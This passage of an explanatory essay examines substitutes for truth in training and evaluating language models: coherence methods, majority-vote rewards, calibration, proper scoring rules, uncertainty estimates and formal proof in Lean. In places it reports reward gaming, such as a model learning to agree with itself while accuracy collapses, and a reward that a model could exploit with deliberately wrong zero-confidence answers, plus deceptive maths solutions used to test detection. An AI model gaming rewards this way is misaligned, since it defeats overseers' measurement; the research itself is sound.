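A probe trained with correct labels avoids this problem but may still be inconsistent. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled statements and tested them on the negations. A probe passed if it separated true negations from false ones better than chance, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, but passed on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, so consistency may depend as much on the model as on the probe.

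More recent methods look for consistency among a model's answers. *Internal coherence maximization*, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), takes a list of unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the labels that best predict one another. The algorithm changes labels one at a time and scores the resulting set by how probable the model rates each label given all the others, with a penalty for contradictions. The researchers then train the model on the final labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as matching those of training on correct labels, but points out that the scoring takes a lot of computation, which restricts the method to questions with few possible answers.

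The method can only find distinctions already present in the model. Wen and colleagues also tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than guessing. It labels maths solutions well, presumably because "correct" and "incorrect" are already prominent categories in a model trained on a great deal of mathematics.

### Majority vote as a reward

Another way to do without an answer key is to ask the model the same question many times. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated a model's most common answer to each maths problem as correct and rewarded every attempt that reached it. The model's scores on competition problems rose substantially.

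Lewis's remark about false stories helps to explain why. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 30 per cent of its attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over dozens of different numbers. The correct answer then wins the vote easily, and training makes it more frequent. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in 40 per cent of its attempts, that answer wins, and training makes it more frequent instead.

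The attempts are not independent witnesses in the sense Lewis's argument requires. They all come from the same model, so even if we know the correct answer, seeing the model make a certain mistake once gives us reason to expect the same mistake again. Asking a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of what the model tends to say, but does not correct a misconception it has learned.

A model could also get the maximum reward by answering "1" to every problem, because it would always agree with itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a collapse of this general kind. Training on the model's own majority answers at first worked about as well as training on correct ones. With further training, the model learned to agree with itself whether or not it was right, and its accuracy fell sharply. The drop didn't show up in the reward,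 because the model's agreement with itself was higher than ever.

### A theory of why coherence can help

Qiu and colleagues try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers to a list of questions as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the set, where the model sees the earlier answers when it assigns a probability to the next. With the sign reversed, this is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model, so the model can compress a more coherent set into fewer bits.

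The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most probable answer to each question. In one example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, which is the most coherent set. The remaining 0.7 is split evenly among four combinations, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, at 0.175 each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each appear in two of these combinations, so each has a probability of 0.35. If the model's probabilities are right, mayonnaise on both is more likely to be entirely correct, but mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries gets more answers right on average, 0.7 out of two instead of 0.6.

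To connect coherence with accuracy, the theory needs some correct answers. Suppose that we know the correct answers to N questions, which we drew at random from the list. Let L be the number of bits that a set of answers takes to write down. Then with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the set on the whole list differs from its accuracy on the N known questions by at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

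With 1,000 known answers and 95 per cent confidence, a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe will be within about 32 percentage points. A set that takes 1,000 bits could be off by 100 points, which makes the bound useless. Coherence helps because few sets of answers have short descriptions, so one that does is less likely to fit the known questions by luck.

L depends on the model that supplies the code. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of answers chosen to do well on the known questions while remaining short to describe. This bound is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. (Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits we need if we base the code on the wrong distribution.) The researchers recommend a pretrained language model, one trained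 to predict a vast amount of text, as the closest approximation available. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The method therefore still relies on truth, because it assumes that the model approximates the distribution behind the correct answers.

The researchers acknowledge that the theorem covers only the worst outcomes, where δ is very small, and that a method with the best lower bound may still do worse than others in ordinary cases. They have not compared the method with alternatives or proved that maximising coherence with *no* correct answers, as people do in practice, achieves the same thing. They conjecture that it does.

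They also consider whether their method might settle on a conspiracy theory, which can be highly coherent. They argue that this is unlikely because a pretrained model has absorbed so much text that a false system contradicting that text will score badly. This is the coherentist's reply to Russell again, with the training text in place of the beliefs people actually hold. The reply works against the story that Jane Austen was hanged, but much less well against a popular misconception, which is in the training text and fits with much of the rest of it.

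In the main experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered 100 school maths problems per run. In each of 40 rounds, it answered some problems again while shown its current answers to other problems. Coherence did lead towards truth here, since average accuracy over 100 runs with the best setting rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent, and from roughly 30 to 40 per cent on separate problems.

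Each run's best round averaged 45.9 per cent, about ten points above the final result, and usually came about halfway through. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates the difference. The researchers suggest stopping when accuracy starts to decline, but noticing the decline requires an answer key. In early trials, the process sometimes collapsed onto a narrow range of coherent but poor answers. To reduce this, the researchers drew half of the new answers from the original model, without showing it the latest answers.

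A second experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to some hard maths problems and, on instruction, convincing but incorrect solutions. A very weak model (0.6 billion parameters) gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time. But when the researchers measured, within groups of about five related solutions, how much each solution helped to predict the others, the honest solutions scored higher.

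The result is striking because the weak model could hardly have followed the mathematics. The researchers go further and claim that making many related answers plausible together is equivalent to being truthful. Russell's novelist is a counterexample if her fiction is coherent. The researchers acknowledge that their deceptive solutions were constructed for the experiment and that the method might miss deception that arises naturally or through training.

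### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

The probability axioms set a precise standard of coherence. They require, for example, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. Someone who gives 0.7 to "It will rain" and 0.6 to "It will not rain" should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back one dollar whether or not it rains.

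In September 2026, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether two models meet this standard. The models were Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with public weights. The test had 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other 60 were medical research questions, with the labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive".

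For every label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applied. These questions gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The researchers also asked once per item which label was right. They obtained probabilities from Qwen both by measuring the chance that its first word would be "yes" or "no" and by asking it to state a probability.

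| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 | 32 of 480 | 200 of 480 | 57 of 480 |

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its errors were about five times larger than random variation between repeated requests would explain. The sum of its probabilities for the three labels should be 1, but it averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-word probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen leaned towards "no" both when asked whether a label applied and when asked whether it did not apply.

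Qwen's two sets of probabilities erred in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence is due to how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Some of it may also be due to sensitivity to wording. Jev's answers to "not this label" and "one of the other two labels", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060, almost as much as its average error on negations. Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for negations almost perfectly.

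Jev was also somewhat more accurate. The label it rated most probable matched the reference answer for 63.8 per cent of items, compared with 56.3 per cent for Qwen's first-word probabilities. But two systems are too few to establish a connection between coherence and accuracy, and the axioms do not imply one. A program that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would pass all of these checks without reading the questions. The researchers could, however, detect one error about the world without an answer key. Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.38, but the average should have been 1/3 because the researchers had made sure that exactly one of each item's three labels was correct.

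## Calibration in place of truth

A program is *calibrated* if, for every probability x that it assigns, a share x of the claims given that probability are true. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A program that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 without reading the question is coherent. If exactly one label is correct for every question, the program is also calibrated, because a third of the labels that get 1/3 are correct.

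Calibration is an attractive target for anyone who has to give an opinion without being sure. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, a dry day doesn't make her wrong, and rain doesn't make her exactly right. Over a year, however, her forecasts can match the weather well or badly.

The definition of calibration contains the word "true", so calibration depends on truth by definition as well as by measurement. It requires less than truth in one respect, because a calibrated forecaster can be right that 70 per cent of a set of days will be wet without knowing which ones.

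### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose two forecasters judge the same 100 claims, 60 of which are true. Forecaster A gives every claim a probability of 0.6. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 50 claims, 45 of which are true, and 0.3 to the other 50, 15 of which are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is much more useful. Someone who relies only on the claims B rates at 0.9 will be right nine times out of ten, whereas A's forecasts give no reason to prefer one claim to another.

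The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast for each claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A's squared gap is 0.16 on each of the 60 true claims and 0.36 on each of the 40 false ones, for a score of 0.24. B's squared gaps average 0.09 on her first 50 claims and 0.21 on the rest, for a score of 0.15.

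Forecaster C sorts the claims exactly as B does but exaggerates, giving 1 where B gives 0.9 and 0 where B gives 0.3. C is not calibrated, since a tenth of the claims she is certain of are false and nearly a third of those she rules out are true. Her Brier score is 0.20, which is still better than A's.

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination.

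Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of true claims among those given that forecast. Uncertainty is the score of someone who forecasts the overall share of true claims for every claim, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in each group with the same forecast and the overall share.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
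|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

C could become as good as B by replacing every 1 with 0.9 and every 0 with 0.3, without learning anything about any particular claim. Such relabelling would not help A, because A has treated all the claims alike.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to announce the probability she really believes. The Brier score is proper. If she believes that the probability of a claim is p and announces q, her expected penalty is

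p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q = p. The squaring matters because if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed a claim to degree 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

Calibration error on its own is not a proper score, because a forecaster can sometimes improve it by announcing probabilities she doesn't believe. Suppose she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on ten days, and it rains on only five of them. If she then gives a 70 per cent chance that the sun will rise on each of the next seven days, twelve of her seventeen forecasts will have come true, or about 71 per cent. Her Brier penalty for each sunrise forecast would be 0.09, compared with 0 if she had forecast 100 per cent.

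Proper rules can also rank forecasters differently. The *logarithmic score* penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is proper, but it gives an infinite penalty to C, who gave a probability of 0 to 15 claims that were true. A therefore beats C on the logarithmic score but loses to her on the Brier score. Choosing between the two rules requires deciding how bad it is to be certain and wrong. Computing either score requires knowing which claims are true.

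### A faulty answer key

In practice, people have an answer key, a stored list of verdicts. Suppose each verdict in the key for the 100 claims has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Of the 50 claims that B rates at 0.9, the key will on average mark 41 as true (90 per cent of the 45 true ones and 10 per cent of the 5 false ones). Of the other 50, it will on average mark 17 as true. So a forecaster calibrated to the key will say 0.82 and 0.34 where the true rates are 0.9 and 0.3.

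If we score both forecasters against the key, this forecaster gets 0.186 and B gets 0.190. B's probabilities are closer to the truth, but someone who trained forecasters on the key would correct B. The harm is small here, but the problem is general, because calibration is always measured against whatever supplies the verdicts.

Random errors are the easier kind to correct. They pull the forecasts towards 0.5, and anyone who knows the error rate can undo the effect: (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. She can estimate that rate by checking a sample of the verdicts against a better source. Suppose instead that the five false claims in B's first group are popular misconceptions, and that the author of the key believes them. The author then marks all 50 claims as true, and a forecaster who is calibrated to the key will be certain of all 50. Her forecasts agree perfectly with the key, so comparing the two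 will not expose the mistake.

### Calibration as the truth of a degree of belief

In the 1980s, the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony gave calibration a more fundamental role, treating it as roughly the equivalent of truth for beliefs that come in degrees. A belief held to degree 0.6 cannot match the facts in the simple way that a full belief can, but on their view it can match a frequency.

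The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) distinguishes two versions of calibration as a goal. A degree of belief of 0.2 in a claim is *actually* calibrated if a fifth of all relevantly similar claims are true. It is *hypothetically* calibrated if the share would approach a fifth as more and more similar claims came into existence. Defenders of both versions used them to argue that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. For example, the share of days with rain and the share without it must add up to one, so degrees of belief of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in no rain cannot both be calibrated.

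The difficulty is deciding which claims are "relevantly similar". "Brutus killed Caesar" resembles other claims about Roman murders, claims that depend on Plutarch, and claims about Brutus, and the share of truths may differ between these groups. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of calibration treat a person's way of grouping claims as part of her state of mind, rather than saying that one grouping is correct, and van Fraassen held that her degrees of belief and the form of the claims together determine the grouping.

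This makes calibration depend heavily on how finely someone sorts claims into groups. Forecaster A is calibrated because she puts all 100 claims into one group. At the other extreme, if no other claim is relevantly similar to the claim about Brutus, that claim forms a group of its own. The share of truths in the group is then 1 if Brutus did it and 0 if he didn't, so the only calibrated opinion is complete certainty of the right answer. Calibration is therefore the same target as truth when each group contains one claim, and it becomes easier to reach only as the groups grow.

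Hypothetical calibration has another problem. If someone tosses a coin exactly 1,000 times, it requires a fact about how often the coin would have landed heads in 1,001 tosses. Peirce's successors faced a similar problem when they appealed to what inquirers *would* agree on if inquiry went on forever.

Teddy Seidenfeld raised two more objections in 1985, one about the long run and one about the short run. The long-run objection uses a theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982. If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together, and she learns the outcomes as she goes along, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Since this is true of every coherent forecaster, long-run calibration cannot help her choose between coherent opinions.

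Seidenfeld argued that scoring people on calibration encourages them to hedge in the short run. Suppose that B's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are exactly right for each claim and that the claims are independent. The shares of claims that are true will still differ a little from 0.9 and 0.3 by chance. If B announces what she believes, her expected calibration error is 0.003. If she announces 0.6 for everything, it is 0.0015, because the share of truths among 100 claims is easier to predict than the share among 50. A judge who cares only about calibration therefore gives B a reason to forecast as A does.

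The philosopher James Joyce objected in 1998 that calibration can favour opinions that are further from the truth. Forecaster D, for example, gives 0.99 to each of the 60 true claims and 0.01 to each of the 40 false ones. She is closer to the truth than A about every claim. But she is slightly miscalibrated, because all of the claims she rates at 0.99 are true, so A scores better on calibration.

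Joyce concluded that the basic aim is *accuracy*, which means having a degree of belief close to 1 in what is true and close to 0 in what is false. He argued from this aim to the probability axioms as well. The person who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a total squared distance from the truth of 0.45 if it rains and 0.65 if it doesn't. If she had given 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the totals would have been 0.405 and 0.605, so she would have been more accurate whatever the weather. Joyce showed that, for a whole class of accuracy measures, every violation of the axioms has this defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, such arguments appeal to a purely intellectual loss, while the older betting arguments appeal to practical losses.

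The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. With plain distances instead of squared ones, the two pairs of probabilities above tie in both kinds of weather, and the person has no reason to change. Patrick Maher defended plain distance against Joyce as a natural measure. Critics usually reply that this measure is improper because it rewards people for exaggerating, but this reply assumes that 0.7 can be a reasonable degree of belief.

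The case for accuracy still seems stronger than the case for calibration. It explains why calibration is worth having, since calibration error is one part of the Brier score, and why A's kind of calibration is worth so little. But anyone who aims for accuracy has given up looking for a substitute for truth, because accuracy is just closeness to the truth for degrees of belief.

### Why tests reward guessing

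The same issues arise for language models, which compute a probability for every word they might produce next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that one kind of calibration causes false answers. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text. At this stage, a model is calibrated in a minimal sense if the outputs it rates as probable make up about the same share of its own output as of the text. This calibration is measured against the text, so a model can have it and still produce many falsehoods.

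Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects people with their dates of birth. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how many further facts are missing from the text. A model that imitates the text will still state birthdays for people who don't appear in it, and nearly all of these will be wrong. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these mistakes, but it would predict text poorly.

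Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. Even a date guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this grading. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

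They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points by answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (The paper prints 2 points for 75 per cent, but this does not fit its formula.)

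A test with several thresholds would show whether a model's behaviour fits its chances of being right, without requiring it to state a probability. This is useful in practice, since few people want a chatbot to say it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. The graders still need an answer key, so a perfect score would show that the model's behaviour fits its chances of agreeing with the key.

### Putting calibration in the reward

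Other researchers have made models state their confidence and rewarded them for stating it well. The usual reward for training on questions with known answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

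c − (q − c)².

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99, and an incorrect one receives a reward of −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

Both terms are necessary. Without the first, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, encourage this. Not every proper scoring rule works for the second term. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never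 exceeds 1.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. (Unlike Murphy's version, this measure does not square the gaps.)

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
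|---|---|---|---|
| Trained question type, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Trained question type, reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets of questions, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets of questions, reward with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first row is what we would expect from a model that always claims to be certain but is wrong on 37 per cent of the questions. The new reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty, without the new reward, lowered the calibration error to 0.34 at best. On maths problems, the new reward reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

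Much of this improvement is the kind C could get by relabelling. A model that was right 62 per cent of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21 requires no ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The model did acquire some of that ability. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one has the higher confidence about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, or chance, under ordinary training.

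The results on other questions are less reassuring, because the average gap of 21 percentage points is large. Damani and colleagues add that the model may still be highly confident in several answers that contradict one another. The training also calibrated the model to a particular way of marking. For the first set of questions, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored answer exactly, so the model learned to estimate its chance of producing that string of characters.

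### Uncertainty measures without an answer key

Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a model's uncertainty from its behaviour, without any stored answers. One measure is *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Others are based on whether repeated answers agree or on how the model's internal activations change from layer to layer.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, argue that such measures are unreliable because they describe the model and not the correctness of its answers. Suppose a model completes "The man who gave Caesar the fatal wound was" with "Brutus" half the time and "Cassius" the other half, and the rest of the answer is predictable in both cases. The entropy is the same for both answers, so we can't use it to tell which one is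 correct.

Their general result limits how well any score can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Let AUC be the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, p the share of answers that are correct, and I the *mutual information* between score and correctness, which measures how much one tells us about the other. Then

|AUC − 1/2| ≤ √[I / (2p(1 − p))].

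If half the answers are correct and I is 0.01, for example, the AUC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. How much information a given measure carries has to be found by experiment, because the theorem does not determine it. In tests on five small models, the results varied greatly. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, one measure of changes between layers had an AUC of 0.75 for Qwen-3-4B but 0.18 for Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma's incorrect answers usually got higher confidence than its correct ones.

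The proposed remedy is to collect some answers whose correctness is known and train a small network to convert each raw score into the probability that the answer is correct. For one model, Ministral-3-8B, this reduced the average calibration error by 17 to 27 percentage points on three sets of questions, but raised AUC by only 3 to 5 points.

The small gain in AUC is expected, because the network's only input is the raw score. In one case, the raw score was the probability that Ministral-3-8B assigned to its own answer being true. On science questions, the conversion reduced the calibration error from 17 points to 3 but raised the AUC only from 0.50 to 0.51. Much like forecaster A, the converted score is well calibrated but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, so they report both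 figures.

Any flaw in the method's verdicts also affects its results. Srey and colleagues assume a "truth function" that marks every answer as correct or incorrect. In their experiments, the reference answers of three public question sets serve as this function, though the researchers don't explain how they decided whether a model's answer matched the reference. One question asks which model of the atom is often called the planetary model. The language model answered "Rutherford model", but the reference answer is "Bohr model", and people use the name for both. The conversion reduced the confidence in this answer from 0.69 to 0.27, and the researchers list this example among their successes.

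The researchers tested the effect of bad labels by deliberately corrupting some. With 10 per cent of the labels corrupted, the improvement in calibration on the science questions shrank only from 26.7 points to 25.7. With half of them corrupted, the improvement on the questions about obscure subjects fell from 21.6 points to 5.6. These results are encouraging about careless mistakes, but they don't cover an answer key whose author shares a popular misconception with the model. The researchers advise against using the method for open-ended tasks that have no clear right answer.

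### Matching confidence to evidence

A model with calibrated probabilities can still mislead people if it doesn't express them. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70 per cent and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but every reply has the form "The answer is X", so a reader can't tell that three in ten are wrong. He attributes this to training on human ratings, because he thinks raters prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones.

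DeVilling proposes that models should match the confidence of their language to the strength of their evidence. He expresses this as a ratio:

Φ = average confidence of expression / average support from evidence.

A value near 1 means the model's assertions are about as confident as its evidence allows. A much higher value means they are overconfident, and a much lower value means they are needlessly cautious.

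This changes the target from truth to *warrant*, or how well the evidence supports a claim. A claim with strong warrant can still be false, but warrant has the advantage of applying to single claims. Someone who asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies gains much more from hearing why historians disagree than from knowing that the model is right about 40 per cent of such questions.

The ratio of expressed confidence to support is not yet defined well enough to train a model with. One could measure confidence by looking for hedges such as "probably", and support by checking how far an answer overlaps with retrieved documents. These measures are on different scales, so a ratio of 1 means nothing until somebody decides how much evidence a "probably" requires. Averaging over many answers can also hide errors. If a model expresses a confidence of 0.9 where the support is 0.5, and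 0.5 where the support is 0.9, the ratio of the averages is 1, although the model is overconfident in the first answer and underconfident in the second.

DeVilling presents the ratio as a guide to what training should aim for and offers no experiments. He concedes that measuring support from evidence is unsolved, because overlap with documents depends on which documents were collected, and counting citations may reward long answers over accurate ones. One of the stand-ins he suggests is calibration error on claims that have sources, but computing it requires knowing which of those claims are true.

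## Formal proof in place of mathematical truth

Measuring calibration requires someone who knows which claims are true. Mathematicians have a standard that doesn't require such a person. A *formal proof* is a list of sentences in an exact language, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A claim is *provable* in a system if it has a formal proof there.

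Suppose a system writes 0 for zero and S for "the number after", so that S0 is one, SS0 is two and SSS0 is three. It has two axioms for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). Here is a proof that 2 + 1 = 3:

1. SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0), by the second axiom.
2. SS0 + 0 = SS0, by the first axiom.
3. SS0 + S0 = SSS0, by using line 2 to replace part of line 1.

A program can check the proof just by comparing strings of symbols, and nobody needs to know whether 2 + 1 is 3 to write or run the program. So neither the definition of provability nor the way we measure it depends on truth. Provability is also much easier to recognise than truth. Nobody knows whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as Goldbach conjectured, but anyone with a computer can check whether a purported formal proof of the conjecture is valid.

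Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language and skip the obvious steps. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out that mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus for centuries. A growing number also use Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. People or AI systems may find a proof by any method, and then a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks every step. A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof, but programmers have written independent kernels, so a sceptic can check the proof again with a different one.

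### What provability leaves out

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a fixed system cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser strengthened this result, known as the first incompleteness theorem, to cover every consistent system that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Each such system has an arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor refute.

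Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, so the language of arithmetic can express "n is the number of a proof of sentence m". He used this to construct a sentence G that amounts to "no number is the number of a proof of G". Suppose the system proves G. Then that proof has a number, and the system can confirm this by calculation, so it also proves that G is false. A consistent system can't do both, so it does not prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

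The ease of checking proofs creates the gap between provability and truth. Checking is a calculation, so arithmetic can define provability, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define arithmetical truth, so the two must differ. Adding the Gödel sentence G as an axiom does not close the gap, because the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own.

If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, someone who accepts only what she can prove will miss some truths but won't accept any falsehoods. She may be able to prove a missed truth by moving to a stronger system. Goodstein's theorem, for example, concerns sequences of natural numbers that usually grow enormous but always eventually reach zero. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, can't prove the theorem, though ordinary set theory can.

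### Why anyone trusts a proof

A system is *sound* if everything provable in it is true. People want proofs because they believe their systems are sound, so the rationale for formal proof depends on truth.

A critic of truth might try to replace it with consistency, which logicians can define without the word "true". Consistency is enough for some claims. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and any system strong enough for arithmetic could prove that it was one by checking every pair of smaller primes. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove the conjecture unless it is true. The same goes for Fermat's Last Theorem and for any other claim that a calculation would refute if it were false. In the 1920s, David Hilbert hoped to secure the whole of mathematics by using elementary methods to prove its systems consistent.

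Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ended most of that hope. It shows that a consistent system strong enough for a reasonable amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The previous section showed that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove this conditional itself, so if it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which we know it can't.

The theorem also shows why consistency is not enough in general. Take Peano arithmetic and add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic of its own consistency, yet the added axiom is false. Mathematicians prefer the original system because they think its axioms are true. Ease of checking can't explain their preference, since a program can check proofs in both systems equally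 easily.

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove. In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent if standard set theory, with some added assumptions about very large sets, is consistent. But someone can then ask whether the stronger system is consistent. This is the upward regress again, and in practice it stops at axioms that mathematicians find evident or have used for a century without meeting a contradiction. Such trust can be misplaced. Frege believed the axioms of his own system for arithmetic until 1902, when Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction, through a derivation that a program could have checked line by line.

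### From the informal claim to the formal statement

For most working mathematicians, a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended is a much more common problem than inconsistent axioms. A formalization is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the original, and the kernel does not check this.

Lean's conventions provide simple examples. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's designers had to choose values for operations that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. Subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0, and division by zero returns zero. These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent, because the symbols stand for slightly different functions from the familiar ones, but they can mislead a reader.

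| Claim | In ordinary mathematics | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| For natural numbers a and b, a − b is never negative | False, since 2 − 5 = −3 | Provable, since 2 − 5 = 0 |
| Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 | False | Provable, with x = 0 |
| For natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a | True | False, since (2 − 5) + 5 = 5 |

Suppose a programmer at a bank wants to prove that no customer can overdraw an account. He represents the balance a and the withdrawal b as natural numbers and proves that a − b is at least 0. Lean accepts the proof, although a customer with 2 euros can still withdraw 5. If the programmer had used integers, which include negative numbers, he could not have proved this.

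*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a more elaborate example. A hypothetical textbook defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always work. The book then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean has a function for the least member of a set of natural numbers, but it returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator who uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the book has no valid definition of r.

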